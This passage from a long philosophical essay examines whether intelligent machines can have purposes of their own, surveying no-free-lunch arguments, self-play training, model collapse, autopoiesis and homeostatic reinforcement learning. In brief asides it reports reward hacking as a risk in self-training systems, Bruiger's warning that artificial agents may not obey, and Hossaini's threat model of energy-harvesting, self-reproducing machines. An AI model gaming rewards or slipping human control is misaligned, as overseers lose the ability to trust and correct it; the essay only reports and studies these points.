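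He answers that the theorem treats every possible problem as equally likely, and most of those problems have no pattern, while our world is full of patterns. For a coin that may be biased, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss, after M heads and N tails, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This is 1/2 before the first toss, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who treated all sequences as equally likely would still give 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row.

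A rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well with that coin after a few hundred tosses, and it can also learn the bias of any other coin. A person can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't. None of these methods is best in every imaginable universe, but some work in a much wider range of realistic environments than others, which is all Yudkowsky means by "general". People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't for the same reason, even though neither evolved there.

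He argues that evolution had no reason to build into the brain what every child would get from other people anyway. We therefore can't infer from feral children how much of human intelligence lies in culture, or that no designer could build that part in. Similarly, he argues that any learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot, and that gathering it needn't take decades.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had appeared two months earlier. After three days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries of play and teaching. He saw no strong reason why a more general system shouldn't do the same for reasoning or scientific research. He added that human civilisation had also developed without aliens to learn from.

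I think Yudkowsky is right about the "no free lunch" theorem, and Chollet's later work largely accepts the point. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which doesn't match our universe. But Chollet still thinks that human intelligence is broad only relative to human concerns. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points and surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

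The analogy with Go is weaker. Go has exact rules and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can test strategies over and over. Most scientific research doesn't provide such quick, clear feedback. Some experiments take years, and researchers may disagree about what the results mean. Machines might still learn to do science without human teachers, but we can't estimate how long that would take from three days of training on Go.

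### Skill that people have paid for

In his 2019 paper, Chollet also offers a way to ask how much of a machine's ability is its own. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks. Skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or supplying more data.

Chollet describes a table that stores a vast number of situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored for it. With enough entries, it could master any video game while hardly generalising. When an engineer writes a chatbot's answers by hand, Chollet says, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Samuel said much the same about a machine's intentions. But Chollet allows that a machine that learns may itself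 be intelligent, depending on how far it can go beyond what people gave it.

OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, shows why he thought the distinction mattered. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and used only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

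Chollet turned the definition into a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, in which memorised answers are meant to be of little use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it is still worth asking how much help a machine needed to reach its level of skill, because two equally skilled machines may have needed very different amounts.

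### Environments that nobody made

Chollet also argues that AI is a "fundamentally anthropocentric pursuit". People judge intelligence by tasks they value, and might not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with human ones. This may well be true of what people notice and care about, but an octopus can hide well on a reef whether or not any human has thought of testing it.

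So getting from "ability is relative to an environment" to "ability is relative to a human environment" takes a further premise, that every environment in which a machine can succeed comes from people. Chess comes from people, but the terrain of Mars doesn't, and a rover that avoids the rocks there is succeeding in an environment nobody designed. Astronomers build the telescopes that record starlight, but they don't create the patterns in it. Legg and Hutter's sum covers every environment that a program could simulate, and people will never build more than a tiny fraction of them.

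A more modest version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Whatever may be possible in principle, the most capable machines so far have learned mainly from human games, text and judgments. Whether they need this material is partly an empirical question, and several research groups have tried to answer it by training machines without it.

### Games without human players

DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of games between human players, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games.

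AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network with random settings. Given a board position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to look several moves ahead and choose a move, and the program played both sides this way until the game ended. The rules then determined the winner. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the moves the search had rated highest and the actual result. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

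AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that AlphaZero reached superhuman performance without human-annotated training data. DeepMind still supplied the rules, the winning condition, the learning method and a great deal of computing power. Its later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of consulting the rules while planning ahead. But the game still determined which moves were legal and who had won.

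AlphaZero's approach has been used outside board games, although Chollet said in 2019 that he knew of no such application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used the approach to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, but researchers first had to turn matrix multiplication into a kind of game, with permitted moves and a score.

These programs show that a machine can become better than any human at a task without imitating humans. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines get all their skill from people. It is not evidence about whether a machine's purposes can be independent of people, because people gave AlphaZero the goal of winning, as they did with Samuel's checkers program.

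### Models that set their own exercises

Language is a harder case than Go. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training* points out that language tasks often have no well-defined environment and no reliable automatic way to check an answer. Computer code is a partial exception, since running a program shows what it does.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model that had already learned from text and code both propose exercises and solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. In a *deduction* task, the model gets the program and the 5 and has to predict 13. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the 13 and has to find an input that produces 13. In an *induction* task, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description,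 and has to write the program.

Before adding an exercise to the collection, the system runs the code and rejects programs that don't run, use forbidden operations or give different results each time. The same code runner later checks the model's answers. The model receives one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing exercises of a suitable difficulty. If it solves an exercise in two out of eight attempts, the proposal earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposal earns nothing, because there is little to learn from the exercise.

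This training raised the average score on programming benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6% for a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although none of the exercises were textbook mathematics problems. Its combined average was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems people had selected.

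The "zero" in the title refers to this later stage of training. The model had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and some of the improvement may come from making better use of what it had learned. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish this from new ability. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of task and decided what counts as a good exercise.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions by searching for information. One part of the system proposes increasingly difficult questions and the other tries to answer them. People supply none of the questions or answers. The search agents matched agents trained on human examples, and beat them on several benchmarks, but they still searched documents that people had written. Another recent method, SPICE, likewise builds its exercises from documents written by people.

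Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started without even a pretrained model, using two networks with random settings. One network, the generator, proposes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program. The programs produce sequences of bytes, and the other network, the learner, tries to predict each byte from the ones before it. Neither network trains on text, images or other natural data.

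The researchers then tested the learner on several kinds of natural data it had never seen. Its prediction error followed a predictable curve as they increased the computing power for self-play. It could also pick up patterns from examples within a single sequence, and the two networks found recognisable mathematical sequences during training. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that our world is regular enough for general pattern-finding to work, since a learner trained only on the output of computer programs has an advantage with real-world data.

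Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is an early proof of concept. Even if practice on abstract programs improves a model's predictions, it can't teach the model facts such as the name of the French president. The model has to get those from the world, though not necessarily from a person. People also chose the universal machine, which affects which patterns are easy to generate. Leike and Hutter's results suggest that this kind of choice may matter.

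### Training on a model's own output

Some researchers have argued that machines that learn from their own output will get worse. For example, suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a certain rare word, and a model learns word frequencies from 100 sentences. The chance that the word is missing from all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, the model never produces it, and a second model that learns only from the first can't recover it. Over many generations of models, more and more rare words disappear.

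In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term *model collapse* for the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When prompted with a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The deterioration was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

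Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new output to everything collected so far, and worked out the error exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the second round adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. Ten rounds then add about 1.55 times as much as the first, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

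The dispute continued. In *Strong Model Collapse*, presented in 2025, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even one synthetic example in a thousand can be enough to stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The same year, in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that researchers were using eight different definitions of collapse, and argued that the most alarming predictions rested on unrealistic assumptions, such as the deletion of all real data.

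By 2026, related problems had appeared in systems that write their own exercises. *Dr. Zero* leaves for future work the question of how to prevent performance plateaus and "entropy collapse", in which a model's outputs lose their variety. It also lists reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) is named for a similar loss of variety in the exercises themselves. There is good evidence that a model deteriorates if it learns only from its own unchecked output, but researchers still disagree about how much damage such output does when mixed with human data.

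To avoid collapse, a model needs a check by something other than itself. This could be a person, a code runner or the weather, so the data need not come from people. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving because the rules of Go determined who won, so each result gave it information that its network didn't already contain. A weather model that trained on its own forecasts would gradually stop predicting rare storms, but barometer readings would correct it.

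The systems in the last two rows of this table learned without human data, but people supplied the standard of success for every system.

| System | Human data it learned from or used | Environment and standard that people supplied | What it produced itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Records of human games | Rules of Go and the winning condition | Further games against itself and new strategies |
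| *Absolute Zero* | Text and code from earlier training | Code runner, three types of task and rules for reward | Exercises, solutions and better scores in coding and mathematics |
| *Dr. Zero* | Text from earlier training and documents to search | Search tool and rules for reward | Questions, answers and ways of searching |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | Rules of each game and the winning condition | All its training games and its style of play |
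| Cowsik and colleagues' two networks | None | Universal Turing machine and the objective of predicting bytes | Programs, all the training data and general skill at prediction |

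## Why living things are said to have purposes of their own

AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games, but people had decided what counted as winning, whereas nobody decided that a bacterium should stay alive. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference explains why machines have only the purposes that people give them. On their view, an organism has purposes of its own because it has to keep itself in existence, and no thermostat or chess program has such purposes. This is a better defence of the second premise than pointing out that people build machines for reasons, because it lets us work out what a machine would need to have purposes that came from nobody else.

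### Kant's watch and tree

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the contrast in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it. A watch can't replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches. Its cause lies outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of what the watch was for. But a tree produces other trees and grows by converting what it absorbs into its own substance. Its leaves feed the trunk that holds them up. Kant concluded that each part of an organism exists both because of the other parts and for their sake.

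*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) explains that Kant let us talk about organisms such as trees as if they had purposes, but only as convenient shorthand for physical events that we don't fully understand. Hans Jonas, the critic of cybernetics, found this too cautious. He thought we can know that life has purposes because we are alive ourselves. Being alive may tell us that our own lives have purposes, but it gives us little reason to think that trees' lives do. Later theorists looked instead for a feature of organisms that a biologist could check.

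### How a cell makes itself

Living things are said to have purposes of their own because of autopoiesis, a system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains how this works in a free-living cell. The cell turns nutrients into proteins, the fats that form membranes, and the building blocks of DNA. A new protein is a long chain that works only after it folds into a particular shape, and it folds properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by letting nutrients and salts in and moving waste out.

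These processes all rely on each other. The cell's chemistry and protein folding produce the membrane and its transport proteins. Folding needs the fluid that the transport proteins maintain. The chemistry needs enzymes, which are folded proteins that speed up particular reactions. If any of these processes stops for long, the others stop too.

Theorists call this mutual dependence *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it. For example, an enzyme steers a reaction and comes out unchanged, and a membrane slows the escape of molecules while staying where it is. Constraints eventually wear out and have to be replaced. A system has closure if each of its constraints depends on at least one other to be produced and helps to produce at least one other.

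A greenhouse has constraints too. The glass holds in warm air, the vents direct it, and the controller's circuit governs the vents. But these parts don't make one another, so if a pane cracks, someone has to replace it. A candle flame is a less obvious case because it melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes as physical processes that organise themselves without being alive. Organisms go further by using energy to build constraints, which then help build more.

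Even with closure, a cell has to keep taking in matter and energy from its surroundings, and it will die without food however well its parts support each other.

### From precariousness to good and bad

Di Paolo and Iizuka call a system *precarious* if its component processes would run down without the organisation that connects them. A cell usually falls apart when it stops working, whereas a stopped watch is still a watch after decades in a drawer.

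Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue that things can be good or bad for an organism because its existence is precarious. A cell exists only as long as its own activity maintains it. Some activities and surroundings keep it going, and others destroy it. The cell's organisation determines which are which, so no designer or observer has to choose the standard. They conclude that, for the cell itself, there is something it *ought* to do. They quote Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

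On this account, sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not anyone is studying it, whereas 22 °C is a good temperature for the greenhouse only because its owner wants tomatoes. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) recall a similar remark by the biologist Xavier Bichat, that rocks and planets do not get ill.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a test for whether something is an agent. They reviewed earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and objected that most rely on words such as "goal" and "action", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They proposed counting a system as an agent if it meets three conditions.

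The first is *individuality*, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing its own boundary, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because we decide to treat them as one thing. If every agent needed an observer to say where it begins and ends, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Supplying the energy isn't essential, since a gliding bird mostly uses the wind's. Barandiaran and colleagues express the idea with three equations, where S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment:

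dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, the system and the environment affect each other, as any two things in contact do. In the third, the system at certain times also changes p, a set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other. For example, someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips, but the dive is an action because the diver's own muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely.

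The last condition is *normativity*. An agent regulates its behavior by a norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't follow any norm of hers, so they aren't actions.

Barandiaran and colleagues tried the conditions on five cases:

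| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis (water or other molecules moving without the cell's effort) | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

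The greenhouse controller arguably meets the asymmetry condition, since it changes how the greenhouse exchanges heat with the outside air. But it fails the other two conditions, because it doesn't produce or maintain itself and its owner chose the norm. Franklin and Graesser called a thermostat an agent, so the two definitions differ on the kind of machine that matters here.

The account is still in use. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells (simple forerunners of living cells) to human autonomy.

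### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger uses the same biology to argue that AI systems are not agents and that the current kind of AI research won't produce any. He lists three differences between organisms and algorithms.

First, organisms manufacture themselves. Their most basic goal, staying alive, comes with being a system that does this. An algorithm gets its objective, its data and the computer it runs on from someone else. Jaeger thinks this is also true of large language models, since engineers gave them the task of completing text, however general that task may be. In his view, an algorithm can act only on behalf of an agent.

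The second is embodiment. Cells don't have the separation between software and hardware that engineers build into computers so that one machine can run many programs. DNA specifies the proteins that read and copy it, but it doesn't spell out how they fold, and they work only after folding in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. According to Jaeger, putting a program in a robot doesn't remove this difference, because somebody else still has to provide the sensors and motors. He adds that people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance.

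The third is that organisms live in a *large world*, while algorithms operate in a *small* one, terms Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, target and set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism must work out what is relevant before it can solve anything. Even a bacterium does this when it distinguishes nutrients from toxins.

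Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman developed this point in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argued that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have. A flowerpot can hold a door open, catch a leak or shelter a toad, and there will always be another use. They inferred that algorithms can't discover new uses as organisms do.

However, this part of the case is mostly about ability, and it is much less convincing now. A language model can make good sense of "go easy on the gas", and it can suggest uses for a flowerpot that nobody listed for it. A bacterium has no complete list of uses either. Jaeger could reply that the model is only mimicking an organism, but that doesn't identify anything the model can't do. His definition of general intelligence also includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". By that definition, a machine with only supplied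 goals can't be generally intelligent, however many problems it solves.

Embodiment is more relevant to purpose, since something that people can copy and restore has less to lose. But people can also store some living things. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, with almost no chemical activity, and some grow into children after thawing. So being able to store and restart a system doesn't rule out its having purposes. The claim that machines lack purposes of their own therefore depends mainly on self-manufacture.

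### Bruiger on whose intelligence it is

Bruiger's claim that a tool's intelligence is really its programmer's covers every AI that is not an artificial organism.

His reason is that organisms depend precariously on their environment, so things matter to them. A trainer can reward a dog with food because the dog already gets hungry. A machine has no needs for a reward to satisfy, so achieving a goal makes no difference to it. Using the same word for organisms and machines can hide this difference, as when we say that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine both "pitch", although only the pitcher is trying to get anyone out.

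This may show that the machine's goals aren't its own, but it doesn't show that its intelligence isn't, because a tool can serve someone else's purpose with an ability that nobody else has. If Samuel's checkers program had only his intelligence, it would be hard to explain how it could beat him.

Bruiger suspects that only a true agent could have fully general intelligence, and that a machine able to pursue any goal while having none of its own may be a contradiction. If he is right, the most capable machines would need purposes of their own, which doesn't fit the argument for dependence. He therefore recommends that people build powerful tools rather than agents, and he warns that artificial agents could be no more obedient than human slaves.

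### Whether self-maintenance creates a norm

A bacterium will die if it doesn't find food, but saying that it *ought* to find food is a further claim. An ice sculpture will melt if it doesn't stay cold, yet nobody thinks a melting sculpture has failed to do something it should have done.

Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the sculpture does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas the bacterium works to stay alive. But organisms have other regular effects. According to Jaeger, they use up the sources of free energy around them as fast as possible. Nobody calls this a cell's goal, so there has to be some reason to single out survival.

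One possible reason is that survival helps explain why the cell's parts are there. A cell has transport proteins partly because such proteins have kept it alive. A protein that starts to leak is failing to do what helps keep proteins like it in existence, and no observer had to set that standard. By contrast, we call the greenhouse controller broken when it jams because of what its owner wants from it.

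Self-maintenance gives organisms a norm in a limited sense, which is more than a tendency. Whether survival *matters* to a bacterium is a separate question. Jaeger says that natural agency requires no cognition or intention, and Bruiger says that valuing something need not involve conscious feeling. But if a bacterium has no thoughts or feelings, it isn't clear what "food matters to the bacterium" adds to "food helps to keep the bacterium going". Self-maintenance won't be enough for readers who think that having a purpose means caring about something.

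Biologists also disagree about whether living things really have purposes of their own. The science writer Philip Ball describes the debate in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). He thinks that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, not just appearing to. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes real agents from organisms that only act as if they were agents, and says that talk of "agency" is often just a fancy way of saying that an organism can respond flexibly.

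In a 2025 critique, the theoretical biologist James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco accepts that organisms are goal-directed, but he thinks natural selection explains this. He thinks the claim that they devise their own goals can be tested only in creatures that can report their mental states. Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists they criticised, replied that her idea of agency involves no conscious desire and can be tested.

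If DiFrisco is right, the contrast between organisms and machines weakens, because neither a bacterium nor the greenhouse controller devised its goals. The two would still differ in how they persist. But a defender of the second premise would have to explain why a goal counts as one's own if it came from natural selection but not if it came from an engineer.

### Purposes that survival doesn't explain

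Some organisms do things that shorten their lives. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by *inclusive fitness*, the idea that natural selection can favour behaviour that helps relatives even when it harms the individual. He treats human suicide as a tragic exception that takes considerable effort.

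Inclusive fitness may well explain why bees sting, but it changes the original argument, which was that an organism gets its purposes from the need to maintain *itself*. A bee that dies defending the hive isn't maintaining itself, so the purpose of stinging must have some other source, such as the survival of the colony or of its genes.

Human purposes are harder to explain by survival and reproduction. A nun who takes a vow of celibacy isn't trying to have descendants, and her vow may not help her relatives have any. Someone might spend 20 years on a dictionary or die for a political cause. These are some of the clearest examples of people having purposes of their own, and it would be odd to say that they count only if they promote survival in some hidden way.

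Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that norms can be linked indirectly to biological needs or can belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, including psychological and cultural ones. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly hold that metabolism makes further values possible without determining what they are. A habit, for example, might sustain itself because each repetition makes the next more likely, and a religious vocation might sustain itself through the practices and relationships it creates.

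This account of human purposes is more believable, but it makes machines harder to exclude. If a pattern of activity can create its own norms by sustaining itself, it is no longer obvious that the pattern needs a metabolism. Every known example depends on a living body, and a defender could cite this as evidence that a metabolism is necessary. But it doesn't explain why only living things qualify, which the argument was supposed to do.

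### Present machines and possible ones

Even the stricter form of the argument leaves open the possibility that a machine could have purposes of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues state that their definition of agency isn't restricted to living organisms. Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in designing an autonomous system. The designer would have to create the conditions for the system to form itself, instead of specifying everything it does. Froese and colleagues note that Francisco Varela, one of the biologists who introduced autopoiesis, said in 1979 that people could in principle make autopoietic systems "at will".

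Jaeger is much more doubtful, but mostly about the present kind of computing. He says machines would need an architecture that allows for real agency, a way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and far more adaptable materials. He doubts that anyone will solve these problems soon, if ever. If anyone does create artificial general intelligence, he predicts it will come from a biological laboratory.

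He accepts that a computer can simulate self-production. Researchers have done this with cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change according to simple rules, and with programs that can rewrite their own rules. But the simulated organism doesn't produce the computer or electricity it needs to run. Froese and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a purely computational system could ever be autopoietic. Others avoid the problem by working with chemicals, and have been trying to build simple models of living cells in the laboratory since the early 1990s.

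Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency. They stress that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials. A hammer can be made of many materials, whereas life depends on particular molecules such as DNA and proteins. This is good evidence about existing organisms, but it doesn't rule out a system made of other materials that produces itself.

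Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from a very similar view of life but reaches a more alarming conclusion. He agrees that current AI systems pursue only goals people assign to them. But he argues that machines that gathered their own energy and reproduced could acquire the kind of agency bacteria have, even without being especially intelligent. He wants engineering standards to prohibit machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment.

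The biological argument supports the second premise for machines that don't produce themselves, including every AI system now in use, but it can't show that intelligent machines in general cannot be independent of people. It also connects independence of purpose with material independence, although the two are not quite the same. The patient in intensive care depends on other people for every breath, but her cells still produce themselves. A self-producing machine that relied on people for electricity would be in a similar position, and on this account its purposes could still be its own.

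### Machines built to have needs

Some researchers have tried to give machines something like an organism's needs. One way is to calculate reward from the learner's internal state, as Keramati and Gutkin (2014) do in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides which outcomes earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin proposed their method as a theory of animals, but it also works for a robot.

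They define *drive* as a measure of how far the internal state is from its set-points:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the current value of an internal variable, such as blood sugar or battery charge, and h* is its set-point. The sum covers all the variables, and n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance from the set-points. The reward for an action is the drop in drive (D before the action minus D after it).

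Suppose a robot has a single variable, battery charge, with a set-point of 100, and n and m are both 1. Charging from 40 to 70 reduces the distance to the set-point from 60 to 30, so the reward is 30. Charging from 95 to 100 gives a reward of only 5 because the battery gains less charge. The reward per unit of charge is the same in both cases.

Animals generally find food more rewarding when they are hungrier. To capture this, Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for one variable is the square of the distance. Charging from 40 to 50 then earns 60² − 50² = 1,100, which is 11 times the 10² − 0² = 100 earned by charging from 90 to 100.

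Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set-points, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. The battery example shows why this condition is needed. A robot that charges straight from 40 to 100 gets a reward of 60. A robot that first lets its charge fall to 5 gets a reward of −35, then 95 for charging to 100, so its total is also 60 even though it nearly ran flat. If rewards at the second step count for only 90% of their value, the direct route still earns 60, but the detour earns −35 + 85.5 = 50.5.

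The theory also explains how animals learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner acquired the same response to the signal. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) has since extended the approach to eating over longer periods, using neural networks with many layers (*deep* reinforcement learning).

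Ezequiel Di Paolo had tried a different design in 2000, using simulated evolution to produce simulated robots that steered towards a light. Each robot had two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. The selection process favoured robots that approached the light and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within certain limits. In a mechanism resembling Ashby's homeostat, a neuron's connections began to change when its activity went outside these limits and stopped changing once the activity returned to normal.

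Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, much as psychologists have given people goggles that invert what they see. Their simulated evolution had not prepared the robots for this, and at first they turned away from the light. This pushed their neurons outside the limits, so the connections began to change, and after a long time some robots approached the light again.

However, the robots didn't need light as a plant does. Approaching it kept their neurons within limits only because the selection process had favoured robots that did both. In their 2007 paper, Di Paolo and Iizuka said similarly of robotics in general that the goals of an externally designed robot remain the designer's. They presented their later models as aids to understanding autonomy and said that none came close to being an example of it.

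Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, made a neural network vulnerable to the things it was classifying. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits could in turn raise or lower its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. The researchers tested it under *concept shift*, where the correct labels change over time, so pictures that used to count as threes might start to count as sevens. The homeostatic design helped the network adapt, especially when the labels changed most quickly. It also helped when the speed of change varied.

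Others have continued to study homeostasis in neural networks, though not necessarily to give machines purposes. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) cites Man and colleagues, but the benefits named in its title are efficiency and robustness.

### Whether an installed need is enough

On this account, a need can be a machine's own even if a designer put it there, because the test is how the system keeps itself going now, regardless of who started it. Suppose chemists built a living cell from simple ingredients. They would have chosen the recipe, but the cell would then produce itself and would die without nutrients, just as a bacterium would.

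Existing machines still don't meet this standard. If an engineer changed the battery robot's set-point from 100 to 20, the robot would lose reward for charging beyond 20, and nothing else about it would have to change. Keramati and Gutkin's formula works for any variable and any set-point, so the greenhouse controller could have a "need" for 22 °C. Organisms have adjustable set-points too, as when a fever raises the target temperature. But no adjustment would let a person live with a body temperature of 50 °C, because the proteins that keep her alive would stop working.

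The robot stops when its battery is empty, which is one limit that nobody can change by editing a number. But it doesn't fall apart, and it will work as before once someone charges it. An engineer could give the robot more to lose by adding a circuit that erases its program when the battery runs out, but the engineer could also remove the circuit and leave the robot in working order. Nobody could remove a cell's precariousness in this way, because it comes from the same chemical processes that keep the cell alive.

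Man and colleagues' network comes a little closer, since what it classifies affects its own ability to learn. But the researchers wrote the rule that connects the two, the network doesn't produce any of its own parts, and anyone with a saved copy could undo any damage to it.

Designers may also give a machine needs to make it more useful. That alone wouldn't stop the needs from being the machine's own. A farmer who keeps a hen for her eggs relies on her appetite to get them, but the hunger is still the hen's.

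## Whether a purpose received from others can become one's own

The hen's hunger may be her own because no farmer gave it to her, whereas people do give machines their goals. According to the third premise of the argument for dependence, something with only received purposes cannot act independently of those who gave them. But people receive purposes too. A woman may run a bakery because her parents brought her up to do so. Defenders of the premise must explain why receiving a purpose would rule out independence for a machine but not for her.

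### Goals that serve a designer's goal

Popa thinks the explanation lies in design. Her main example is a program that uses machine learning to monitor a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when it finds one it suggests a helpline. If the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm as a precaution. Popa says the software's workings can't fully explain this caution, and that it makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The program may set itself the goal of getting this patient to call a helpline tonight, but that is a sub-goal of something the designers wanted.

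Popa still counts such a program as an agent in a minimal sense. She borrows the conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent's norm to be its own, but she reads the conditions more loosely. In her view the program's goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it. No one designed an animal's goals of survival and reproduction, and evolution explains them even if the animal can't represent them.

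Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, applies the same reasoning to a machine made of living cells. In 2020 Kriegman and colleagues assembled cells from frog embryos by hand into "xenobots", following designs that an evolutionary algorithm had produced for tasks such as moving about and carrying objects. Popa compares this with a butterfly whose colours mimic those of another species. The butterfly has its colours because they protected its ancestors from predators, without anyone intending it. A xenobot has no such ancestors, so to explain why it moves, we have to mention researchers who wanted something that moved, perhaps so that others could one day use it to deliver drugs inside the body.

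An evolutionary algorithm also selects some designs over others, so a critic might say that xenobots get their functions much as butterflies do. Popa replies that a programmer decides what the algorithm selects for. In a 1991 case, a person picked the computer-generated images that looked best, and the program bred the next generation from those.

Farm animals are a harder case for Popa. The philosopher Kingma points out that dairy cows survived and reproduced partly because they gave more milk than their calves needed. Kingma adds that we could equally say that cows domesticated people, by favouring adults who could digest milk. Popa answers that only the breeders had intentions, and that breeding merely modifies functions natural selection had already produced.

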